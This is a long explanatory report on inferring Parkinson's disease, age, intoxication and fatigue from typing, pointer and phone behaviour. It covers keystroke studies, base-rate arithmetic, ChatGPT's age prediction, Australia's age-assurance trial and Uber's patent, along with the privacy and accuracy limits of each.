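Giancardo and colleagues turned hold times into a single score, the neuroQWERTY index. In a clinic, 42 people with early Parkinson's and 43 healthy people copied a folk tale for about 14 minutes, all on the same model of laptop. The software summarized each 90-second window of typing with seven numbers, four for how common shorter and longer hold times were and three for how much hold times varied. A set of regression models turned these numbers into a score for each window, and the person's index was the average of those scores.

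The researchers trained the models on one of two separately recruited groups and tested them on the other, then swapped the groups. The models' overall AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.75 for a standard clinical test in which people tap two buttons in turn. The models' AUC was 0.92 in the first group, whose patients had been ill for up to about five years, and 0.77 in the second, whose patients were newly diagnosed and had never taken medication for the disease. The newly diagnosed patients are closer to the people an early test would need to find.

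Performance also fell outside the clinic. *Detecting Motor Impairment in Early Parkinson's Disease via Natural Typing Interaction* (Arroyo-Gallego, Ledesma-Carbayo and colleagues, 2018) applied the same method to 25 patients and 27 healthy people whose data had not been used in training. The AUC was 0.83 when they copied a text in the clinic and 0.76 when the software ran in the background on their laptops at home, usually for a week. At home, people typed in short bursts, wrote different things and used different computers.

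Adams reported much higher AUCs, of 0.97 to 1.00. Volunteers installed a program called Tappy that timed their everyday typing, and Adams combined 27 features with eight kinds of classifier. The 103 people in the study came from two samples. The method made no mistakes on the first, which was 53 of Adams's own 217 volunteers. In the second, which was 50 of the people Giancardo and colleagues had recorded, it identified 11 of 12 patients and wrongly flagged two of 38 healthy people.

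The second test is stronger evidence because the training data came entirely from the first sample. But it had only 12 patients, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from roughly 65% to 98%. The perfect score on the first sample is less convincing because Adams had one feature for every two people, and tried various combinations of features, classifiers and settings before choosing the best. In a small sample, that can fit a classifier to chance patterns.

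Later researchers got much weaker results from Adams's public data. Bondade (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable and Reliable Keystroke Biomarkers in Parkinson's Disease*, used data from 80 of the volunteers, half of them with Parkinson's. None of four simple timing measures differed significantly between the groups, and the classifiers had AUCs of 0.38 to 0.46, no better than guessing. Bondade used simpler features than Adams and a sample that must have included patients whom Adams had left out, so this was not an exact repeat. Francesconi, Cappetta and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-dataset Multivariate Time-series Model for Parkinson's Diagnosis via Keyboard Dynamics*, tested more powerful methods on four datasets. By Bondade's account, their eight neural networks had AUCs from 0.46 to 0.92 overall, but only from 0.46 to 0.71 on Adams's data.

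Pooling the studies gives a middling figure that hides this spread. Of the 41 studies that Alfalahi and colleagues reviewed, 25 reported enough data to combine:

| Condition | Pooled AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Variation between studies beyond chance (I²), for AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 94% |
| Mild cognitive impairment and early Alzheimer's | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 87% |

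Because the variation is so high, the average is a poor guide to how any one classifier would perform. Across all conditions, the AUC was 0.89 for data from clinics and 0.82 for data from everyday life. Four of the 41 studies analysed the same 42 patients and 43 healthy people, so their results are not independent of one another. Some studies used special tapping tests instead of ordinary typing, sometimes combined with recordings of walking and voice.

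Small studies tend to report higher scores. Their results vary more by chance, and researchers and journals are more likely to publish the high ones. A small sample is also easier to overfit, as Adams's first test may show, and its members are often unusually alike. Giancardo and colleagues compared people with a confirmed diagnosis with healthy volunteers, many of them the patients' spouses, and excluded anyone with dementia, a sleep disorder or limited use of their arms. In everyday use, a classifier would be applied to all of these people. Bondade attributes the highest published scores to this kind of small-sample inflation. However, Alfalahi and colleagues reported that their funnel plots, which compare each study's result with its precision, were symmetrical. That is some evidence against selective publication, but the plots are hard to interpret when studies differ this much.

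### Age, medication and equipment

Older people type and point more slowly and are more likely to have Parkinson's or dementia, so a classifier can appear to detect disease when it is partly detecting age. Alfalahi and colleagues include a comparison of eight patients averaging 60 years old with eight healthy people averaging 24. Giancardo and colleagues avoided this problem because their two groups had average ages of 59 and 60, and the difference in typing remained after they adjusted for age, sex, education and typing speed.

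Levodopa, a common treatment for Parkinson's, can hide the disease by easing slowness and stiffness. Giancardo and colleagues asked patients to stop taking it 18 hours before the test, and Adams left out everyone who took it. Patients don't normally stop their medication before they type, so a classifier would probably miss more treated patients in everyday life than in these studies. It could also wrongly flag people on sedatives or antipsychotics, who may move slowly without having Parkinson's. Giancardo and colleagues excluded these people.

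The neuroQWERTY clinic tests used one model of laptop so that differences in equipment wouldn't distort the results, but this means they didn't measure how well the classifier works with different keyboards. The home study included different machines, and the AUC was lower, although the change of task and surroundings may explain some of the drop.

### What a flag means for one person

According to Drug Discovery News' *Keyboard typing test could help diagnose Parkinson's disease early*, Adams launched KeySense, a free online typing test that estimates how likely the typist is to have Parkinson's. The pooled sensitivity and specificity figures help readers interpret a positive result from this kind of test.

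About 1% of people over 60 have Parkinson's disease, according to Arroyo-Gallego and colleagues. Among 10,000 people over 60, about 100 would therefore have the disease and 9,900 would not. A test with a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.83 would correctly flag 86 of the 100, but it would also wrongly flag 17% of the 9,900, or 1,683 people. Only 86 of the 1,769 people flagged would have the disease, a positive predictive value of about 5%.

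The result depends heavily on who takes the test and how well it performs:

| 10,000 people | Sensitivity / specificity | True flags | False flags | Flagged people who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60, 1% ill | 0.86 / 0.83 (pooled) | 86 | 1,683 | 5% |
| General population, 0.3% ill | 0.86 / 0.83 (pooled) | 26 | 1,695 | 1.5% |
| Over 60, 1% ill | 0.73 / 0.69 (neuroQWERTY at home) | 73 | 3,069 | 2% |
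| Patients in a specialist clinic, half of them ill | 0.86 / 0.83 (pooled) | 4,300 | 850 | 83% |

The last row is hypothetical and makes the test look better than it would in practice, because people referred to a specialist often have other movement disorders. Adams acknowledges that his method may not distinguish Parkinson's from similar conditions.

A stricter cut-off reduces false flags, but they still far outnumber the patients caught. At its strictest published setting, White and colleagues' classifier caught 243 of the 703 patients (34.6%) and flagged about 31,300 other people (0.1% of the rest). Fewer than one in 100 of the people flagged had announced a diagnosis. Some of the others may have had Parkinson's without ever typing it into Bing, but nobody can tell how many.

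### Comparing people with their own past

Repeating the test is of limited help because the errors are not independent. A healthy person with arthritis who types slowly on Monday will also type slowly on Tuesday. If the errors were independent, two flags in a row would raise the chance of illness in the over-60s from 5% to about 21%, but the real increase would be smaller. Comparing each person with their own earlier typing is more promising, because it cancels out lasting causes of slow typing such as arthritis.

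Gajos and colleagues tested this with 18 people who had a progressive form of ataxia and took the mouse test twice, about 11 months apart on average. A model that compared the two sessions classified 17 as worse and one as improved. A neurologist's rating of the same arm had worsened in only eight, stayed the same in nine and improved in one, who was also the person the model classified as improved. The mouse test may have detected changes too small for the clinical scale. But the comparison included no healthy people, so it could not rule out that the test picked up something else that changed between sessions.

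Day-to-day changes may also be informative. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that fluctuating performance can be an early sign of Alzheimer's disease and multiple sclerosis. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Day-to-day variability in naturalistic key-hold duration*, used Adams's data to calculate the average hold time of 73 patients on each day they typed. The patients had rated the impact of their disease as mild, medium or severe. Day-to-day variation was 32% higher with each step up in impact, but average hold time did not differ. This may help explain why classifiers built on averages did so badly with the same data.

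Medication could account for part of this result. Levodopa's effect varies between doses, and 45% of the mild group and 80% of the severe group took it. Adjusting for the drugs patients reported barely changed the result, but Wang and colleagues did not know when anyone had taken a dose. They also had only one rating of impact per person, so they could not test whether a patient's typing became more variable as the disease progressed.

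A measure used to track one person over time also has to stay steady when that person's condition hasn't changed. Bondade examined this using the neuroQWERTY recordings. The method sorts the gaps between a person's keystrokes into five lengths, then estimates how strongly they favour quick movements over slow ones. When people repeated the typing test weeks later, the measure had a reliability of 0.90, meaning about 90% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between people. It also correlated with the severity of patients' symptoms (−0.61, where a lower score means a weaker preference for speed). But a typing habit unrelated to disease would also be stable, so researchers would have to follow patients as they got worse to show that the measure tracks decline.

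Such monitoring would still face the problem of drift. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues found that recognition from password typing became less accurate within weeks. Alfalahi and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on how long they need to observe someone to see a meaningful decline.

### Profiling without a diagnosis

The low positive predictive value protects people less than it appears to. A doctor needs to know whether a particular patient is ill, but a company may only need a group in which the disease is more common. In the example of the over-60s, a flag raises the chance of Parkinson's from 1% to 5%. A seller of dubious remedies could advertise to the 1,769 flagged people instead of all 10,000 and still reach 86 of the 100 who are ill. An insurer could quietly make its offers less attractive to the same group. Both companies would treat the 1,683 healthy people in the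 group the same way, and might never notice or care.

Search logs allow even sharper targeting. At the strictest setting of White and colleagues' classifier, patients were about 350 times as likely as other people to be flagged. Microsoft already collected these records to improve its search results, and its terms of service allowed the research. *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals* proposes a more benign use, an opt-in service that would screen people for neurological disorders or track a disease they already have. None of these studies describes a company using such flags for advertising or insurance, which health-data law may forbid, but the technical requirements are modest.

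### Traces left by assistive technology

Assistive technology can reveal a disability even to a system with no model of disease, because it changes how input reaches the computer. A screen reader, which reads a page aloud or sends it to a Braille display, lets people jump between headings, links and form fields with the keyboard. A script on the page may record the focus moving from one item to the next and then a click, with no pointer movement before it.

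Switch devices leave an even more regular pattern. Someone who can't use a keyboard may type with a single button while software highlights the rows of an on-screen keyboard in turn, then the letters in the chosen row. If the highlight moves once a second, a letter in the third row and fourth column takes about seven seconds, even if the person knows exactly what they want to write. The times between letters cluster around whole seconds. Eye trackers and head-operated pointers often click once the pointer has rested on an item for a set time, so the pause before each click hardly varies.

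With dictation, whole phrases can arrive at once, with no hold or flight times. Some programs instead send artificial key presses, whose timing may be far more regular than a person's. Single-switch scanning strongly suggests a severe physical disability, but dictation is weaker evidence because many people use it for convenience. Web standards advise against browser features that reveal the use of assistive technology, but the ordinary events a script records may still reveal it.

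A system designed for typical keyboard and mouse use could easily misjudge disabled users. A blind person may take 40 seconds to answer a question because the screen reader is still reading it out, and a system that measures response latency could record this as reluctance or inattention. If a system treats long delays and many corrections as signs of lying, someone with a tremor may look dishonest. Like some people who use screen readers, dictation or switches, bots fill in forms without moving a pointer, insert text in blocks or act at regular intervals, so a bot detector that relies on these signs may block those people. Condrey's test of authorship counted pasted text as fake, and dictated text that arrives in one piece could look much the same.

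Comparing users with their own past doesn't always prevent such mistakes. Someone whose hands hurt on some days may type on Monday and dictate on Tuesday. A monitoring system could misclassify that change as a sudden decline or a different user.

No one knows how often such misjudgements happen. The neuroQWERTY studies, both in the clinic and at home, excluded people with limited use of their arms, so the studies' error rates don't apply to many of the people who rely on this technology. A developer could measure the error rates for disabled users only by recruiting them and testing the system with the equipment they normally use.

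## Estimating age from use patterns and movement

Age makes it harder to detect disease from typing and pointing, because healthy older people are slower too. But a company can use that slowness to help estimate its users' ages. It can also estimate age from account behaviour alone, such as what people ask about, when they are online and how long they have had the account. ChatGPT's age prediction, the main system in use at an AI company, uses account behaviour.

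### Pointer movements, taps and typing speed

Leiva and colleagues trained a neural network on pointer paths, and it detected some difference between age groups from little data. Half of the participants finished the study within about 22 seconds, and the average path had 25 recorded positions.

The network correctly classified 67% of the people in the test set as either 18 to 35 or 36 to 66. Always answering "18 to 35" would have been right for 55%, so the pointer data added about 17 correct answers among roughly 147 people. The network's AUC of 0.71 is also uncertain because the test set was so small, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.79.

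Leiva and colleagues give reasons to doubt two earlier studies of mouse movement that reported better results. Kratky and colleagues recorded visitors to a shopping site over several days and could not verify their ages. Pentel and colleagues combined data from six sources, including keystrokes and questionnaires, and may have let information leak between the training and test sets. Both studies used a type of classifier that did barely better than guessing on Leiva and colleagues' participants.

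Leiva and colleagues chose two broad age groups partly because marketing companies care more about customer segments than exact ages. Such a rough estimate might be useful to a firm selling retirement products, but not to a service that has to protect children, because the study included nobody under 18 and split the groups between ages 35 and 36.

Young children might be easier to identify from how they use a touchscreen. Their fine motor control is still developing, so their taps and swipes should be less accurate than an adult's, and a tablet might be able to distinguish a five-year-old from a parent. But the age limits that matter to most online services are in the teens, and a 17-year-old moves much like an 18-year-old.

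Typing speed is also an unreliable guide to age, because the differences in skill that Dhakal and colleagues measured are large enough to hide the effect of being a year or two older. A slow typist could be a child, a pensioner or a 40-year-old who rarely uses a keyboard. Illness causes further errors, since a 45-year-old with Parkinson's disease may move a pointer like a much older person.

### The signals behind ChatGPT's age prediction

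OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. It uses the person's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is usually active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics people talk about as a signal. Neither page mentions keystrokes, pointer movements or response latency.

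OpenAI has not explained how much weight each signal carries, but hours of use could plausibly help. A teenager's account might be inactive from half past eight until three on weekdays, busy in the late afternoon and follow a different pattern in the school holidays. However, a teacher's account could follow the same timetable and contain many of the same questions about algebra homework. If a parent and child share an account, the model receives a mixture of their habits.

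The stated age is only one of the signals, so entering an adult date of birth doesn't guarantee access to the adult version. The prediction can also change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may be moved to the teenage one.

### What happens to a flagged account

Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed accounts in ChatGPT for Teens when it believes they belong to under-18s (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). People who say they are 13 to 17 also get this version, which restricts graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It also adds reminders to take breaks and encourages students to work through their homework instead of asking for the answer. These accounts get no advertising, according to OpenAI's help page.

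If the prediction moves someone out of the adult version of ChatGPT, their account stays active, and OpenAI sends an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT inviting them to verify their age. Users can also see in their settings whether ChatGPT treats them as under 18, but not the evidence for that judgement. This still makes it easier to challenge than the expertise ratings in *ExPerT*, which the chatbot had instructions never to mention.

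An adult who wants to appeal goes through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. If it receives both, it checks the date of birth and compares the selfie with the photograph on the document. If it receives only a selfie, it has to make a second estimate of the person's age, this time from their face.

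Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of verification. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. Once Persona confirms the person is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teenage restrictions and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

Adults who have been moved by an updated prediction can verify their age at any time. For everyone else, the option depends on the account, so some adults can't avoid the prediction by verifying in advance. People can also email OpenAI to object to its use of their data for age prediction, but OpenAI doesn't promise on its help page that objecting will stop it.

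### How often the prediction is wrong

When OpenAI launched the teenage version of ChatGPT, it had not said how accurate its age prediction was in testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (2026). The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report about OpenAI's plans for an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content. According to Keegan's summary of the report, *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The news site The Decoder also covered the report and put the number of underage users at about 100 million a week.

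That figure concerns only teenagers whom the system missed. It gives no indication of how many adults the system wrongly flagged, and at ChatGPT's scale even a low rate would affect a great many people. Among a billion adults, a false-flag rate of 1% means ten million people. The table combines the reported 12% miss rate with three invented false-flag rates, for a billion adults and 100 million minors:

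| Assumed false-flag rate | Minors flagged | Adults wrongly flagged | Flagged accounts that belong to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 million | 10 million | 90% |
| 5% | 88 million | 50 million | 64% |
| 10% | 88 million | 100 million | 47% |

Flags for age are correct more often than flags for Parkinson's disease because teenagers make up a much larger share of users than patients do of the general population. But the table overstates the model's usefulness because many teenagers give their real age and need no prediction. If half of the 100 million did so, the model would flag 44 million of the other half. At a 1% false-flag rate, about 81% of its flags would be correct.

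The false-flag rate depends partly on where OpenAI sets the cut-off. The company says it defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. That policy should catch more teenagers but also restrict more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have complained of this, though complaints can't show how common the error is.

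Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, found the opposite error in an independent test. It registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. According to the group's *ChatGPT for Teens*, none of the accounts moved to the teenage version, even after testers explicitly said they were 13.

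ChatGPT's replies took the stated age into account, and one began a sentence with "At 13", but the stated age did not change the account's category. A parent who saw such a reply might wrongly assume that the teenage protections were on.

The test covered only a few accounts, all in the San Francisco area, so it can't provide an error rate. A week may also be too short for a system that considers the age of an account and patterns of use over time. Fowler (2026) argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the delay is itself a failure, because seven days is a long time for a child to go without protection. Fowler, whose institute at Common Sense Media ran the tests, wants OpenAI to identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving people access.

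### Other platforms and Australia's trial

Other technology companies sort users by age. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares OpenAI's approach with Meta's teen accounts on Instagram, which have stricter limits on content, chat and privacy than regular accounts. White and colleagues also used Bing's estimates of its users' ages as an input to their Parkinson's classifier.

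An Australian trial assessed more than 60 age assurance technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The trial divided them into verification, which checks documents; estimation, which uses physical features or hand movements; and inference, which draws on other information about a person. By these definitions, judging age from a pointer path is closer to estimation, while ChatGPT's system uses inference.

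*Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E Age Inference* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025) covers nine providers and describes age inference in three steps. A provider finds a fact about someone, confirms that it belongs to that person, and draws a conclusion about their age. For example, if someone's name and address match an entry on the Australian electoral roll, the provider can infer that the person is probably an adult, because people must be 18 to vote. Enrolment in Year 9 at school suggests an age of 13 to 15. Slang typical of preteens suggests someone under 12, but the trial rates that conclusion as low confidence.

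Most of the signals OpenAI names are, like slang, weaker evidence of age than an entry on the electoral roll. The law keeps children off the roll, but a 30-year-old can ask about summer camps at four in the afternoon just as a child can. When several people share an account, it is also hard to confirm which of them a fact describes.

The trial concluded that age inference is viable and effective in Australia. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the assessors worked from providers' own statements, privacy policies, websites and interviews. Their criteria included "Accuracy (as claimed)" and "Reliability (as described)". They reported that several providers had shown high accuracy in real use, but a desk review can't establish how many adults or children a system misclassifies.

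Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, criticised the trial before the final report came out. John Pane, its chair, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over concerns about the preliminary findings. The group's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released* says the evidence contradicted some of the trial's favourable claims about the technology. Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the final report on Australia’s Age Assurance Technology Trial* reported that the industry welcomed the final report, while some academics objected to it.

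The trial distinguished between two uses of inference that affect privacy differently. A website can check once, when someone tries to buy alcohol, and then discard the data. Six of the nine providers kept no raw data. An account-based service can keep monitoring how someone behaves, which the Age Check Certification Scheme warns may lead to profiling and to the reuse of inferences for other purposes. This warning applies to ChatGPT's system, which is account-based and updates its predictions over time.

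### Inference or identity checks

If ChatGPT verified everyone's age, more than a billion people would have to provide a selfie or an identity document. With inference, only the people it flags would have a reason to do so. If it wrongly flagged 1% of adults, the other 99% wouldn't need a check. Inference can also catch children who enter a false date of birth, and it doesn't shut out adults who have no identity documents.

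The drawback is that the system has to profile adults to recognise them as adults. Conversations can touch on health, debt or a failing marriage, and times of use can reveal when someone sleeps. An identity check involves more sensitive documents, but it can happen just once. Age prediction continues until the person verifies their age, so an adult who objects to the profiling may have to hand over a selfie or document to end it.

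Misjudged adults have to do the same to regain full access. TechRadar describes users who were bothered less by the extra step than by being misjudged and having to give more personal details to correct the mistake. Some adults may accept the restrictions instead. This burden would fall most often on people whose habits resemble a teenager's, such as the teacher with the algebra questions.

An adult in the teenage version of ChatGPT will notice that it refuses some requests, and can appeal, but a 15-year-old in the adult version has little reason to complain. OpenAI therefore learns much more from appeals about the adults it wrongly flags than about the teenagers it misses. If the company adjusted the system mainly in response to appeals, it could leave more teenagers unprotected.

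A company could also use an age estimate for purposes other than protection, such as choosing advertisements or adapting a sales pitch to a child, although EU law bans some AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age. OpenAI says on its help pages that it shows no advertising to teenagers, but Common Sense Media found no such commitment in the company's official privacy and legal documents. Teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults can still see advertisements.

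A digital wallet might reduce the need for repeated identity checks and continuous profiling. Three of the providers in the Australian trial were piloting credentials that disclose only that someone is "Likely Over 18". A chatbot could accept one without checking a document or analysing months of conversations. However, the credential would be only as reliable as the inference behind it, and the Age Check Certification Scheme warns that companies could use such credentials to track people across services.

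## Alcohol, drugs and fatigue

Drink, drugs and tiredness come and go within hours, so detecting them means spotting a change in one person's behaviour on one evening. An age estimate can draw on months of activity because age changes slowly. Someone who replies "Yes, that works" at 11.47 at night, after a nine-second wait and two deletions, might be drunk, but they might also be sober and half asleep, or typing with cold hands on the walk home.

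### How alcohol changes movement, and why a sober baseline matters

Studies of drinking usually measure blood alcohol concentration, the percentage of alcohol in the blood. The driving limit is 0.08% in most US states and as low as 0.03% in some other countries. According to the table *Effects of blood alcohol concentration*, coordination and the ability to follow moving objects decline below 0.08%. At 0.08%, balance, reaction time, memory and self-control also suffer, and by 0.10% people slur their speech and react clearly more slowly. Precise movements may get worse at much lower levels. The Physiological Society's *Blood alcohol levels much lower than the legal limit impair hand-eye coordination* describes research at NASA in which some measures of coordination worsened by more than 20% at a concentration of 0.015%. A 75-kilogram person can reach that level with less than half a beer.

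On a keyboard, these effects should appear as longer gaps between keys, more wrong letters and more taps that miss the button. The effect on corrections is harder to predict. Someone who makes more mistakes has more to delete, but a drunk person may also overlook mistakes or not bother to fix them.

Differences between people can easily hide the effect of a few drinks. The slowest tenth of the typists whom Dhakal and colleagues timed took about four times as long between key presses as the fastest tenth. If alcohol slowed everyone by 20% (an invented figure), the fast typists would still be more than three times as fast when drunk as the slow typists when sober. A system that compared everyone with the average user would mostly pick out slow typists, whereas comparing people with their own sober typing would reveal the change.

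Even a good baseline doesn't show how much someone has drunk. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *S-ADL* that the same blood alcohol level affects different abilities in different people. In some earlier studies, scores on certain mental tests stayed the same or improved as people drank more.

The way people walk may also show that they have been drinking. Stanford Medicine's *Souped up smartphones can gauge intoxication by measuring walk* (2020) describes an experiment in which 22 volunteers walked along a hallway with phones strapped to their backs, first sober and then after drinking. Brian Suffoletto, who ran it, thinks an unsteady walk may reveal intoxication before slurred speech does. Lee and colleagues are more doubtful, because many people with an alcohol concentration below 0.08% show no obvious change in simple movements such as walking.

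### Tests that people take on purpose

The most accurate phone-based estimates come from asking people to perform set tasks. Mariakakis, Parsi and colleagues built an app with five such tasks, described in *Drunk User Interfaces* (2018). Users type, swipe, react to a signal, choose between possible reactions, and hold the phone flat and still with a finger over the camera, which measures their heart rate. Wobbrock, who helped develop the app, reports in *Situationally-Induced Impairments and Disabilities* (2019) that the whole test takes just over four minutes.

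Over a week, fourteen people performed tasks on a phone at various blood alcohol levels. A machine-learning model estimated each level from their performance and the phone's sensors, and the researchers compared the estimates with breathalyser readings. The average error was 0.005 percentage points, so an estimate for someone at 0.08% would typically be about 0.075% or 0.085%. The spread around that average was ±0.007 percentage points, so some estimates were much further off. The correlation between the estimates and the breathalyser readings was 0.96.

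Wobbrock gives a slightly smaller average error of 0.004 and says the app used "personalized models" for each user. Mariakakis and colleagues describe a general model that accounts for "user-specific learning". In both accounts, the estimates depended on adapting the model to the individual, so they might be less accurate for a first-time user.

Lee and colleagues thought that a sample of 14 people was too small and that simple reaction tests could miss mild impairment. They gave 40 students measured amounts of soju, a Korean spirit, and had them do everyday tasks on a phone, such as arranging a meeting by text, looking up the weather and transferring money. The students repeated the tasks three times at each of three alcohol levels: sober, 0.03–0.04% and 0.07–0.08%.

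The researchers tested their classifiers on people whose data they had not used in training. The best classifier for separating the highest level from the other two had an AUC of 0.78 and an accuracy of 81%, compared with 67% for always choosing the larger group. Accuracy was lower, at 64%, for telling all three levels apart, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Ten of the 20 most informative measures in the three-level test concerned typing, including the time between characters and the rates of errors and corrections. Data from the weather search and the text message alone, which took a minute or less, gave about 80% accuracy in the two-group test.

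These results are much weaker than those from *Drunk User Interfaces*. The lack of a personal baseline may be one reason, since Lee and colleagues trained their classifiers without any results from the person being tested. But the two studies also used different tasks and scoring methods. All 40 students drank, and no sober group did the same long series of tasks for comparison, so tiredness or practice could account for some of the change between levels.

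### Detection during ordinary phone use

To detect drinking without asking, an assistant would have to use whatever the person typed, wherever they were, instead of fixed tasks. The review *Measurement Properties of Smartphone Approaches to Assess Diet, Alcohol Use, and Tobacco Use* describes two studies that tried this approach. In one, 38 young adults with risky drinking habits ran an app in the background for 28 days. It recorded the time, their movements, their calls and texts and, on Android phones, their typing speed. At ten each morning, a text message asked what they had drunk the day before, so the data on drinking depended on their memory. The other study recorded location, movement, nearby Bluetooth devices and phone use from 241 people on ten weekend nights, but not typing speed.

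Both apps collected information about drinkers' circumstances as well as their movements. A classifier could do well by learning that someone usually drinks on Fridays, without detecting any effect of alcohol.

In *Enhancing Interpretable, Transparent, and Unobtrusive Detection of Acute Marijuana Intoxication*, Bae, Chung and colleagues (2025) followed 33 people aged 18 to 24 for up to 30 days. Participants wore a Fitbit, carried a phone that recorded movement, location and noise, and rated how high they felt from 0 to 10. The researchers divided the recordings into five-minute windows and trained a classifier to label each one "not intoxicated", "low" or "moderate-intensive".

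The combined phone and Fitbit classifier was right 99% of the time, and the phone-only version 97%. But 97% of the test windows were "not intoxicated", so always giving that answer would have done about as well as the phone alone. The results for the strongest category are more informative:

| Classifier | Moderate-intensive windows found, out of 143 | Other windows wrongly flagged as moderate-intensive |
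|---|---|---|
| Phone only | 87 | 50 |
| Phone and Fitbit | 108 | 14 |

These figures are also likely to be too high for new users. Bae and colleagues split the windows at random, and a typical session lasted 75 minutes, or 15 windows, so the classifier could be trained on most of someone's evening and tested on the rest. The most informative feature was the time of day. People reported 39% of their sessions between nine and midnight, while the "not intoxicated" windows came from days when they hadn't used cannabis. A classifier trained this way might flag someone at ten in the evening because they often smoke then, even if they are sober.

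Work on other drugs is at an earlier stage. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions*, a 2026 review, found little phone-based research on cannabis or opioids. One opioid study used a phone's microphone as a short-range sonar to track breathing, which slows dangerously in an overdose, but tested the method in an operating room. *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a prototype for clinicians that passes phone and Fitbit recordings from cannabis users to a language model. Deuber's *Moving Beyond the Simulator* (2025) examines drunk-driving detection with driver-facing cameras and vehicle data.

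### Sleep and time of day in search logs

The largest study of tiredness and typing, *Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing* (Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues, 2017), analysed 18 months of Bing searches by 31,793 people in the US. These users had agreed to link their searches to data from a Microsoft wristband that recorded when they were in bed. The data covered about 3 million nights, along with 69 million keystrokes and 7 million clicks made on computers rather than phones.

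Bing sends a request for suggestions each time someone types a letter in the search box. The researchers used the time between two requests as the time for one keystroke. Delays in the connection changed by less than a millisecond from one request to the next, so they almost cancelled out. The researchers also measured how long people took to choose and click a result.

On average, people typed fastest a few hours after waking and slowest during the hours when they would normally be asleep. Keystroke times varied by 31% over the day. People who usually went to bed early were slowest at about four in the morning, while those who went to bed late were slowest at six or seven. The pattern also held within individuals, so it wasn't just a result of slower typists being online at night.

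Time of day, time since waking and the length of the previous night tend to go together. To separate them, Althoff and colleagues fitted a model that adds up their effects:

keystroke time = constant + effect of the key + effect of time of day + effect of time since waking + effect of time in bed + unexplained remainder

Time of day accounted for a difference of about 40 milliseconds between the best and worst hours, and time since waking for about 42. Time in bed accounted for only 12, and people typed fastest after seven to seven and a half hours. In a separate comparison, one night of less than six hours added about four milliseconds to each keystroke, compared with nights of seven to nine hours. After two such short nights in a row, people typed 4.8% slower the next day and took six days to recover, partly because they often slept badly again that week.

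The study could measure an effect of four milliseconds because it had so many keystrokes. For one person on one day, it had very few, about 22 for each recorded night. Suppose the gaps between a person's keystrokes have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. The typical error in an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of keystrokes:

- for 22 keystrokes, 100 ÷ √22 ≈ 21 milliseconds
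- for a million keystrokes, 100 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.1 milliseconds

With 22 keystrokes, the error is five times the effect of a short night's sleep. An assistant would often have more typing than that, and 1,000 keystrokes would reduce the error to about three milliseconds. But more keystrokes from the same evening wouldn't remove the effects of the time of day, the task or the person's health, and a well-rested person at four in the morning could easily type more slowly than a tired one at noon.

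Althoff and colleagues didn't test whether they could identify a tired individual, and they didn't record alcohol use or illness. People who went to bed at least an hour later than usual typed about 14 milliseconds slower per key the next day, even if they spent a normal amount of time in bed. Some of them had probably been drinking, which could have contributed to the slowing. Typing was also slower after nights of more than nine hours, perhaps because some people were ill. Only 6% of the users were women, so the averages may not apply equally to everyone.

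The researchers suggest using such data to schedule demanding work for the hours when people perform best. An employer could also use it to monitor staff for fatigue, which the EU's definition of emotion excludes.

### Uber's patent on "unusual" passengers

In December 2016 Uber applied for a patent on a system that combines many of these signals, and the application became public in June 2018. Axios' *Uber researches AI system to detect users in "unusual state"* (2018) noted that the application never defined an unusual state, though drunkenness seemed a likely example. The patent, O'Herlihy, Merchant and colleagues' *Predicting user state using machine learning* (2020), mentions a passenger who is unusually tired and has trouble finding the car.

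The system would record typing mistakes, deletions, typing speed, how accurately the passenger taps buttons, the angle of the phone and walking speed. It would then subtract the passenger's own average from each measurement. For example, if someone who usually makes one typing mistake when ordering a car and walks at 1.4 metres per second instead makes four mistakes and walks at 0.4 metres per second, the model would receive +3 and −1.0. It would also receive the place, the time and the day of the week, and would return the probability that the person is behaving out of character.

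Depending on that probability, Uber could warn the driver, choose a well-lit pickup point, send a driver with relevant experience or keep the passenger out of a shared car. If the probability is very high, it might not send a driver. These responses are mostly protective, though a company could use the same prediction to sell to people when their judgement is poor.

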